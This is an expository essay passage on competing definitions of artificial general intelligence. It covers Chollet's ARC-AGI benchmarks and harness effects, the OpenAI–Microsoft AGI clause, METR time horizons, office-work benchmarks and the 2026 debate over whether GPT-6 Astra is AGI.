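The evaluator also has to choose the range of tasks, and Chollet chooses the tasks that matter to humans. Human intelligence is specialised. People are good at finding the shortest route through a handful of points on a map, but worse than a simple rule of thumb at finding the longest. Chollet therefore rejects measuring intelligence on an absolute scale, including the universal measure that Legg and Hutter proposed, and regards the human range as the only one we can assess at present. Chollet allows that a machine could learn more efficiently than people,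 or over a wider range.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we ordinarily mean by the word. The ratio also gives odd results, since an old surgeon who now learns slowly would score below a bright student, though we would rather have the surgeon operate. Chollet offers his definition as a useful target for research, not as the one true definition, and it is easier to defend on those terms.

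### Puzzles and games without instructions

Chollet published a benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, along with the definition. ARC Prize, a foundation he started with Mike Knoop, runs it and its successors. In each task the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, and has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver then has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. Every task has a different rule. To keep priors equal, the tasks require no language or facts, only ideas that children have by about age four, such as that objects persist and that small collections can be counted. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has the same format but more complex rules. At least two members of the public solved each of its tasks.

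Keeping the test tasks secret was not enough to protect the benchmark. While working on a task, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the benchmark's colour code, although nobody had mentioned that code to the model. Chollet and colleagues concluded that its training data had included a lot of ARC material, and that a model can overfit to secret tasks if they resemble the public ones closely enough. In terms of the ratio, the developers had added priors, intentionally or not.

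ARC-AGI-3, released in spring 2026, replaces the grids with 135 small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. It has to learn what the controls do by trying them, guess what counts as winning, and carry what it has learned into the next level. Before the launch, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, and an AI system's score depends on how its number of actions compares with that baseline. Each action yields evidence about the game, so the count is a practical substitute for "experience" in Chollet's ratio.

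ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two people solved each one. OpenAI estimates from the published logs that the average tester would score 48%. People who gave up on a level lower that average but don't affect the human baseline, which includes only those who finished.

The ARC-AGI-3 score also leaves out priors, one of the two parts of the denominator in Chollet's ratio. Counting actions measures what a system learns during a game, but not what it brought from training. If a developer had trained a model on thousands of home-made games in the same style, the model would need fewer actions. Chollet's ratio would attribute that difference to priors, but the ARC-AGI-3 score would not.

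### From under 1% to 100%

Every leading model scored below 1% at the launch. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). Chollet said at the time that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*.

The next models did no better, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how they failed. Models often identified that a button rotated an object but never worked out what the rotation was for. They also mistook new games for old ones, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted actions testing the wrong rules. Opus 4.7 once completed a first level in 37 actions on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. That level was forgiving enough for this to work, but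 the same mistake made the model fail the next one.

| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | standard |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | OpenAI's adapter |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | not stated |
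| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | not stated |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | not stated |

The November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that lists one score per model without the harness used. Its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches the run with OpenAI's adapter, so the November scores probably come from similar set-ups. They should not be compared with the 62.7%.

The same table suggests that the games measure something the grids do not. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scores 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

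### The model or the harness

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% on the simple games in ARC-AGI-3 was surprising, because by July 2026 the model had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol had to work out the game afresh each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed the harness to keep the reasoning and summarise old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that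 it uses one set-up without any company's special settings so that the comparison is fair.

When GPT-6 Astra appeared in September, ARC Prize tested it with both the standard harness and the adapter. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. Across six levels of reasoning effort, Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness at full effort. TNW also admits that its own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though the two scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness,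 the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is still a large gain.

The standard harness is better for comparing one company's model with another's, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because human players remember why they made their last move. People who had to forget their reasoning after each action and rely on notes would surely have done worse, though nobody tested this. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should still be able to solve the games in the standard harness, but it is hard to see why general intelligence should require coping with a handicap that no human tester had.

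Chollet's ratio can be used to judge whether a harness is legitimate. A harness that contains information about the games adds to the system's priors, so the system should get less credit for its score. A harness that only lets the model remember its own thoughts adds no such information. OpenAI's adapter seems legitimate because it uses features that any developer can switch on for any task. Judging other harnesses requires knowing what they contain. TNW reports that Nvidia's harness took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to completing every level, but how much credit Opus deserves depends on what Nvidia's engineers put into the harness.

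A model cannot play a game of many moves without some kind of harness, so anyone who says that a model has or hasn't reached AGI needs to specify which combination of model and harness they mean.

### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, meaning the benchmark can no longer measure improvement. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* largely agrees. With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected machines to remain less efficient than people even after they could finish the games.

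ARC Prize nevertheless declined to call Astra AGI, and it had said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games cover a small part of that, because they have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format, whereas real work is often open-ended. Knoop said that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", which is weaker than saying that Astra is not AGI. The AI researcher Toby Walsh similarly says in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here. Experts disagree* that the benchmark tests one part of intelligence and that there will probably never be a single test for all of it.

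The definition is also vague about what "efficiently" covers. Astra is more efficient than people in the number of actions it takes, but probably far less efficient in energy. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a tester's brain uses in a 90-minute session would cost about 0.6 cents as electricity, while Astra's test runs cost between $17,000 and $50,000. The comparison is rough because the prices of Astra's runs cover much more than electricity. Chollet's formula leaves out energy, time and computing power, though the 2019 paper suggests that others might add them.

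Chollet's view has shifted. The abstract of a 2025 talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, states that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues still described machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation as science fiction. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that, after Astra's results, Chollet said progress had been twice as fast as expected and brought forward his forecast for AGI.

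Chollet had also proposed a simpler test in December 2024, by which AGI has arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI". ARC Prize is now looking into benchmarks for open-ended innovation and for AI systems that improve themselves, neither of which is easy for regular humans. If it can find only tasks of that sort, then by Chollet's test AGI has arrived. But there may still be easy tasks left to try, such as ones that need long-term memory, which ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test because each game is over in one sitting.

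### Adaptation without the human yardstick

Pei Wang also defines intelligence by adaptation but doesn't measure it against people. His *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines it as the capacity to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has limited computing power, has to respond in time, and must accept tasks that its designers did not foresee. The definition sets no level of performance, so a clumsy robot that keeps learning from its mistakes could qualify. A program with a perfect answer stored for every question would not, because it doesn't adapt. Models that stop learning when their training ends, except for what they pick up within a session, also fit the definition poorly.

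In a 2025 overview of the field, Michael Timothy Bennett describes AGI as an "artificial scientist". A scientist has to decide what to find out, choose experiments, work out causes and revise mistaken theories, all with limited time and data. A player of ARC-AGI-3 does some of this on a small scale, but someone else has designed the puzzle and made sure it can be solved. Bennett's standard is much higher than Wang's, and most people would not meet it unless everyday experiments, such as those of a cook or a toddler, count as science.

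In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, want to drop the word "general". They argue that people seem general only because we judge them by the tasks they can do. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is bad at chess by the standard of an ordinary computer. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains never have enough, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

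Superhuman adaptable intelligence is a different proposed goal: a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also learn important tasks that are beyond us. Its proponents would measure progress by how quickly the system learns. They reject Chollet's definition as inconsistent because he calls human intelligence general while admitting that it is general only in a limited sense. The disagreement is mostly about the word "general", since both sides think that humans are specialised and that speed of learning is what should be measured.

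Their case for specialised systems is more substantial, but it relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. That average gives equal weight to problems with no pattern, and Chollet had already pointed out that the problems we meet in our universe do have patterns. Although the theorem rules out a system that is good at every possible problem, one system might still be good at all the problems people care about.

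Superhuman adaptable intelligence is also hard to measure. Somebody has to decide which tasks are important, just as somebody had to choose the valued tasks for *Levels of AGI*. ARC Prize could judge that Astra learned quickly by comparing it with 500 people who had played the same games. Tasks that no human can do have no human baseline, so testers could compare machines only with one another.

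## AGI as the ability to do paid work

Some definitions of AGI take an employer's point of view and judge a machine by its economic output, with little regard for how quickly it learned to do the work. In practice, these definitions have been about as hard to apply as a list of mental faculties, even though people already keep records of wages, hours and profits. One of them led to a dispute between two very large companies.

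### OpenAI's charter, phrase by phrase

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous" systems that "outperform humans" at "most economically valuable ...". In it, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. Keeping this promise depends on the definition, because someone has to be able to tell when AGI is near, as well as when it has arrived.

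A **highly autonomous** system works without a person approving each step. OpenAI doesn't specify how long the system must keep working or how often it may ask for help. A program that drafts a contract but needs a lawyer to check every clause is not highly autonomous, even if it saves the lawyer most of a day.

OpenAI's charter requires a system to **outperform** people. Sarma and colleagues call their definition similar to the charter's, but they set a lower bar by accepting work "at or above human level". The charter also doesn't specify which people the system must outperform, or whether it must do so on quality, speed or cost. A translation program that costs a thousandth as much as a professional could take most of the professional's work even if it made slightly more mistakes.

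What counts as "most economically valuable work" depends on whether we measure it by jobs or by wages. In a town with six care workers who earn $30,000 a year each and four engineers who earn $90,000 each, a system that could do all the engineering but none of the care work would cover 40% of the jobs and two thirds of the wages. Physical work counts, since OpenAI didn't exclude it, but unpaid work, such as raising one's own children, does not.

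The value of work also changes once machines can do it. Two centuries ago most people worked on the land. In rich countries machines now do most of that work, food is cheap, and farming is a small part of the economy. If office work follows the same pattern, the tasks that AI systems take over will lose value, and the tasks they can't do will make up a growing share of valuable work. A system could therefore be able to do most of the work that was valuable in 2018 but not most of the work that is valuable when the system is built.

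Even careful paraphrases change the definition in OpenAI's charter. Fortune (2025) defined AGI as a system that performs most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. That version omits autonomy, excludes physical work and requires only that the system match humans, not outperform them, so a system could satisfy it years before it satisfied the charter.

### Every task, every occupation, or a changed world

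Surveys of AI researchers have used a stricter standard called high-level machine intelligence, which is reached when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They have also used full automation of labour, which is reached when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply. In the 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median predicted date for high-level machine intelligence was 69 years earlier than the one for full automation of labour.

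These answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations should not be later than the date for tasks. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation also requires deployment across the economy. But Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, so this explanation doesn't fit their question. It seems more likely that respondents read "occupation" and thought of particular surgeons and shop assistants and everything they do in a day, but read "task" and thought of something small and well defined.

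The median date for every task had also moved 13 years closer since a survey one year earlier, and the median for every occupation 48 years closer. Framing a question differently, without changing the definition, could shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still described this survey as the most recent large one.

"Transformative AI" is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, according to METR. This definition doesn't compare AI with workers, and it sets no minimum for how general or capable the AI must be. A narrow system that designed cheap fusion reactors might qualify. If governments banned the use of a machine with every human ability, that machine might not. Nobody could confirm that AI was transformative until the changes to society were well under way.

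Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has proposed a similar test, based on whether the world economy grows by 10% a year. At that rate it would double in about seven years, compared with 23 years at 3%. Anyone can look up the result, but growth also depends on wars, laws, energy supplies and how quickly firms reorganise, so low growth would be weak evidence about what the machines could do.

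### The Microsoft clause

OpenAI's definition gained legal force in 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company and received a licence to sell products based on OpenAI's technology. The licence covered only technology that fell short of AGI. The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to techyes.pages.dev's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system" that meets the charter's other conditions. The charter's plural, "systems", could include a thousand narrow programs that together cover most work, whereas the contract's singular seems to require one system that can do all of that work.

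OpenAI's board, which then had six members, would decide when the company had attained AGI, VentureBeat reported. The AGI clause was meant to prevent one profit-driven company from having sole control of such a powerful technology, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*. Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the clause in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy, The Information reports.

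In 2023 Microsoft invested another $10 billion, and the companies added a second test, "sufficient AGI". According to The Decoder, Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined, using a method of calculation that Microsoft had approved, that its AI could generate the maximum profits to which investors were entitled. Microsoft's maximum was then $92 billion. The total for early investors was about $100 billion, according to a report by The Information that Willison (2026) quotes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

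OpenAI had capped its investors' profits, and the $100 billion threshold was that cap, not a figure drawn from a theory of intelligence. Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights only when the technology could earn enough to pay the company everything it was owed. GeekWire quotes a 2019 email in which Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, remarked that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies".

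Press accounts differ on whether OpenAI had to earn the money. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* reports that the systems had to generate these returns. That would have put AGI many years away, since OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029. The wording that Willison quotes requires only "the ability to generate" them, which the board might have satisfied with a forecast. Willison's version is more credible because it follows the documents more closely. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) supports the size of the sum, citing court evidence that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 contain the $92 billion target. The companies' announcements of 2025 and 2026 don't mention a profit threshold.

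By 2025 AGI no longer seemed a fantasy, and OpenAI and Microsoft had financial reasons to interpret the definition differently. Futurism reported that OpenAI's executives had discussed declaring AGI on the basis of a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer, though programming is only one occupation and far from most economically valuable work. Nadella dismissed talk of imminent AGI as hype and "benchmark-hacking". The negotiators also considered replacing AGI with superintelligence in the contract, which would have let Microsoft keep its rights for longer.

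Under the terms with Microsoft that OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify it. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its access to confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first, and its rights to models and products until 2032 regardless of the panel's decision. The announcement does not name the panel's members or give the definition of AGI they would apply. On 27 February 2026, the two companies said in a joint statement, published by OpenAI (2026), that the contractual definition and the process had not changed, again without describing them.

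Two months later, on 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement with Microsoft. Microsoft's licence lasts until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments continue until 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison concludes that the clause is dead, and he is almost certainly right, because fixed dates now settle the questions that had depended on the panel.

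The vague definition was harmless as a mission statement, and it even helped the two companies sign a contract, since each could expect an outcome it liked. It became a problem when a decision on whether AGI had been achieved seemed possible and one company would profit from "yes" and the other from "no". The profit threshold was more precise, but it did not measure how general a system was. A company could earn $100 billion from a narrow product, while the owner of a truly general system might earn very little if competitors gave away equally good systems. The panel would have been neutral, but its members would still have had to decide what "most" and "outperform" meant.

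OpenAI has since relied less on the term AGI. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April focus less on AGI than the company's charter did. Altman and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, now aim to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. According to The Decoder, they intend to "define what that means" when they get there, so the new goal, like AGI, lacks a clear definition.

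### Time horizons

Researchers can measure progress towards doing paid work without the yes-or-no answer that a contract needs. METR's time horizon is the closest thing to a measure of "highly autonomous". It is the length of task that a model completes with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A 12-hour horizon at 50% means that the model has an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, though the model may finish much sooner.

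METR first timed people on about 170 software tasks, which took from two seconds to eight hours. It paid them extra for speed or success and took the geometric mean of the successful times, according to a review of the study on the blog emptysqua.re. It then gave the same tasks, with no time limit, to 12 models released between 2019 and 2025. For each model, METR fits a curve that shows how the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% horizon is the task length at which that probability is 50%. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nearly two hours for o3. Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, reached about 12 hours, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026).

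Few employers would keep a worker who failed half the time, so METR also calculates the horizon for an 80% success rate. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, and its odds of success halve whenever the task doubles in length. Its 80% horizon would be 3 hours, because an 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and the odds at 12 hours are even.

- At 12 hours the odds are 1 to 1, or 50%.
- At 6 hours they are 2 to 1, or 67%.
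- At 3 hours they are 4 to 1, or 80%.
- At about 7 minutes they are 99 to 1, or 99%.

The same model therefore has a horizon of 12 hours, 3 hours or 7 minutes, depending on how reliable we need it to be. A 50% success rate is enough for a mathematician looking for a proof that a computer can check, but a payroll department needs something closer to 99%.

The 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, so it slightly more than tripled each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's January 2026 update, puts the recent pace at about tenfold a year but forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. METR's definition of AGI includes complex projects that last for months. One month of work is about 167 hours, 14 times Opus 4.6's horizon. Starting from early 2026, the horizon would reach one month in spring 2028 at the 2019–2025 pace, or in spring 2027 at tenfold a year. Requiring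 80% reliability would add two more doublings in the example above.

Horizons this long are less certain than the early ones. METR (2026) reports in the update that it measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. It also found that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks it includes. Leaving out the people who failed probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. The original tasks all come from software, where AI companies have put much of their effort, so a horizon of a month would not show that a model could do a month of a nurse's work, or even of a lawyer's. The figures also lag behind the models. METR warns in its running list, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may take some time to measure a new model or may skip it, and Opus 4.6 has already had several successors.

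### Benchmarks of office work

Other benchmarks cover more of the work people do at a desk. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which tests complex professional tasks. Astra also scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work done through typed commands, according to OpenAI figures that the AGI Society collected.

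A benchmark score doesn't measure how long the work took, which matters to anyone paying for it. OpenAI estimates that Astra needs about 40 minutes for each OSWorld task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and needed about 75 minutes. Astra's score is only seven points higher, but it successfully completes about 1.1 tasks an hour, about twice Sol's rate of 0.5.

The value to an employer of a system that scores 72.6% depends on how hard it is to find the other 27.4%. If a mistake is obvious, as when a program won't run, someone can try again. If checking an answer takes as long as producing it by hand, the system saves almost no time.

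### Why tasks do not add up to a job

Errors accumulate when one task depends on another. If a job requires five tasks in a row and a system has a 72.6% chance of succeeding at each, it will complete all five only about 20% of the time (0.726⁵ ≈ 0.20). This calculation assumes that failures are independent and that nobody corrects them. A system that can find and fix its own mistakes will do better, so the ability to check its work may matter more in a job than a few extra points on a benchmark.

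A model can also pass a test without doing work that would satisfy an employer. In the SWE-bench benchmark, models repair real software and automatic tests check the result. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* reports that human maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions. An experienced colleague would have known those conventions. Benchmark tasks come with instructions and a scoring rule, whereas much of a real job is finding out what needs doing, remembering what the client objected to last month, and deciding when the work is good enough.

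Some jobs include work that a system can't do at all. Suppose an accountant works 40 hours a week, and an AI system can do 32 hours of that work, or 80%, but can't meet clients or sign off accounts, which take the other eight. A firm with five such accountants might then need only one, who would spend the whole week on meetings and sign-offs. If every occupation were like this, machines would pass the charter's test if we counted hours of work but fail it if we counted occupations, because they couldn't do any occupation in full.

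Employers can reorganise jobs around AI systems, however, so a system could produce most of an economy's output without being able to do any one job in full. A dishwashing machine can't do a kitchen porter's job, because it can't clear a table or scrub a floor, but restaurants rearranged the work around it and it now washes most of the plates. Firms could reorganise office work in the same way, giving AI systems long runs of tasks whose results can be checked and leaving the rest to fewer people.

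## Whether the AI systems of 2026 count as AGI

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and within three days senior people at OpenAI and Nvidia had said that AGI was here, without naming a test that Astra had passed. Most of the researchers who agreed or disagreed with them had a definition in mind, but their definitions usually differed, so much of the dispute was about what "AGI" means.

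### What Brockman and Huang claimed

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether GPT-6 Astra qualifies, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* reports that at the launch briefing Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and suggested that people might one day look back on Astra as the model that marked its arrival. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman made a vaguer prediction about how people would use the term, saying that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold".

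Brockman came closest to giving a criterion in the same interview, when the interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning after its training ends. Brockman replied that the main thing is that a system can learn from its user and adapt to the user's needs. He considers it a detail whether the system stores its memories in the model itself or in notes it writes. Hendrycks and colleagues would call the notes a contortion. Brockman didn't specify how much a system must learn or how long it must remember what it learns, so nobody can test Astra against this criterion.

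Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, was blunter, posting on 6 September that "AGI has arrived" and that Astra had trained on 100,000 Nvidia chips. Fortune (2026) reports that an earlier post, since deleted, put the number at 300,000. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang did, since Nvidia sells the chips. This is a reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't make the claim false.

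Huang had already announced AGI once that year. In March the podcaster Lex Fridman asked when an AI could start a technology company and build it up to a value of $1 billion, and Huang answered, "I think we've achieved AGI". He added that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay that valuable. Unlike the September post, this claim came with a test for AGI, but Fortune (2026) comments that few AI researchers accept this definition, because building a successful company might not require the full range of human mental skills.

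OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently described AGI on a podcast as "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age.

### The tests Astra has and hasn't taken

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, an association of AGI researchers, compared Astra's results with the tests proposed for general intelligence since 1950. It found direct evidence on reasoning, computer use, software, science and professional work, but none on several other abilities. For two of the best-known tests, Alan Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. The imitation game requires a machine to pass for a person in conversation, and the Lovelace Test requires a system to create something that its designers cannot explain from how they built it.

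Some of the other proposed tests require a robot. In the coffee test, a machine enters an unfamiliar kitchen and makes a cup of coffee, and in the robot student test, it enrols at a university and earns a degree. A language model cannot take such tests by itself, but this does not count against it under definitions of AGI based on mental ability alone.

The society also warns against giving one system credit for another's work. OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of the AGI claims. According to OpenAI, an internal model stronger than Astra produced the proof, and the company then used Astra to put it into a form that a computer could check. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but it doesn't show that Astra is an AGI.

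Marcus, in answering Huang, pointed to a test with a definite pass mark. On 30 December 2024 Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, had agreed on ten tasks and a bet. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had just left OpenAI, will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if AI can do fewer than eight of the tasks by the end of 2027. Otherwise Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. They grade the tasks by the people who can do them:

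- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists; do much the same for a new novel; write engaging and accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; reliably produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
- **The most proficient humans:** write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

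Ten separate systems would not count, but engineers may adapt a system to each task at a reasonable cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. A panel of judges decides. Marcus and Brundage agree that eight successes would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

To pass, a system must do eight of the tasks. Ordinary adults or experts could do only six of them, so the system must also do at least two that are difficult for even the most gifted people alive. Probably no human could do eight, so a system could fail this test and still match any particular person.

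On launch day, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had done any of the ten tasks. An anonymous blog post, 0dev's *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, says that Marcus later credited Astra with one or two. The post is weak evidence, but the claim is plausible. The most likely candidates are the video games, given Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, and the proofs, given its work on Navier–Stokes. Both require more than Astra has shown. ARC-AGI-3's games are much simpler than most commercial ones, and the clarified rules for the proofs require success on all 20 papers, which come from different areas of mathematics.

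### The case that AGI is already here

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the AI researcher Peter Norvig declared in a 2023 essay that AGI had arrived. Their evidence, as Musser describes it, was that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas calls language an "AGI-complete" task. To predict the next word well, a model has to learn a great deal about the world as well as grammar, and people can then ask it to do an open-ended range of tasks.

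Human beings seem to be a counterexample, because some people who lose their language to brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean division between language and reasoning, and that today's models can use other programs for tasks they do poorly. He explains how a model trained on text could become general, but not how well it performs any task. He doesn't need to, because his definition sets no minimum level of performance. GPT-4 had already qualified as AGI under that definition, so Astra's release didn't change whether AGI existed.

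Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*, set a higher bar. We don't give our colleagues a decisive test of general intelligence. We infer it from what they do, and become more confident as they do harder things. Chen and colleagues propose to treat machines the same way, with three tiers of evidence that Erika Johnson of UC San Diego summarises:

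- The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert tier requires gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

In February 2026, they judged that leading models already met the first two, and that general intelligence doesn't require the third, which few humans reach. They concluded that general intelligence in machines exists "by reasonable standards", as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

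Chen and colleagues have a good answer to critics who point to a missing ability. A mathematician who develops amnesia is still intelligent, so a model that forgets everything overnight might be too. But the same mathematician could no longer do most jobs, or most of what a well-educated adult does in a week. Their case is therefore strong if AGI means a mind that deserves to be called intelligent, but much weaker if it means a machine that can do what people do. "Competent practical reasoning" is the vaguest item in the expert tier and the one an opponent would dispute.

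The consultancy Forrester reaches the same verdict in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. It published its criteria in August 2025, so it could not have fitted them to Astra. Forrester defines AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building its own tools. It finds that Astra builds tools well, learns only within a session, and collaborates unreliably. Astra still passes because a system at Forrester's first stage, "competent AGI", needs to work only within a specific domain and under close supervision, which hardly seems general.

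### The case that it is not

Ben Goertzel has been using Astra and told Musser that it does nothing Goertzel couldn't do alone, only faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first complaint is odd when the standard is human ability, because a machine that can do a leading AI researcher's work in less time is well above the human median at that work. Goertzel's verdict therefore depends on creativity, for which neither Goertzel nor OpenAI has offered a test.

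Joscha Bach's objection is about efficiency. Bach wants a machine that is smaller than a human mind and has read much less than a person, but learns and reasons much better. Chollet also cares about how a system acquires its skill, but asks only for human efficiency. No person would meet Bach's standard, since it requires a system to outperform people with a smaller mind and less reading.

Marcus's objection is about reliability. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply to Chen and colleagues that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones. They argue that a good benchmark result can come from a process that fails elsewhere. In one experiment, people and language models often gave news sources the same reliability ratings, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people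 tended to withhold judgment while the models answered confidently. In an older example, psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them. The pigeons could then do this with new photographs, but nobody concluded that they could reason about people.

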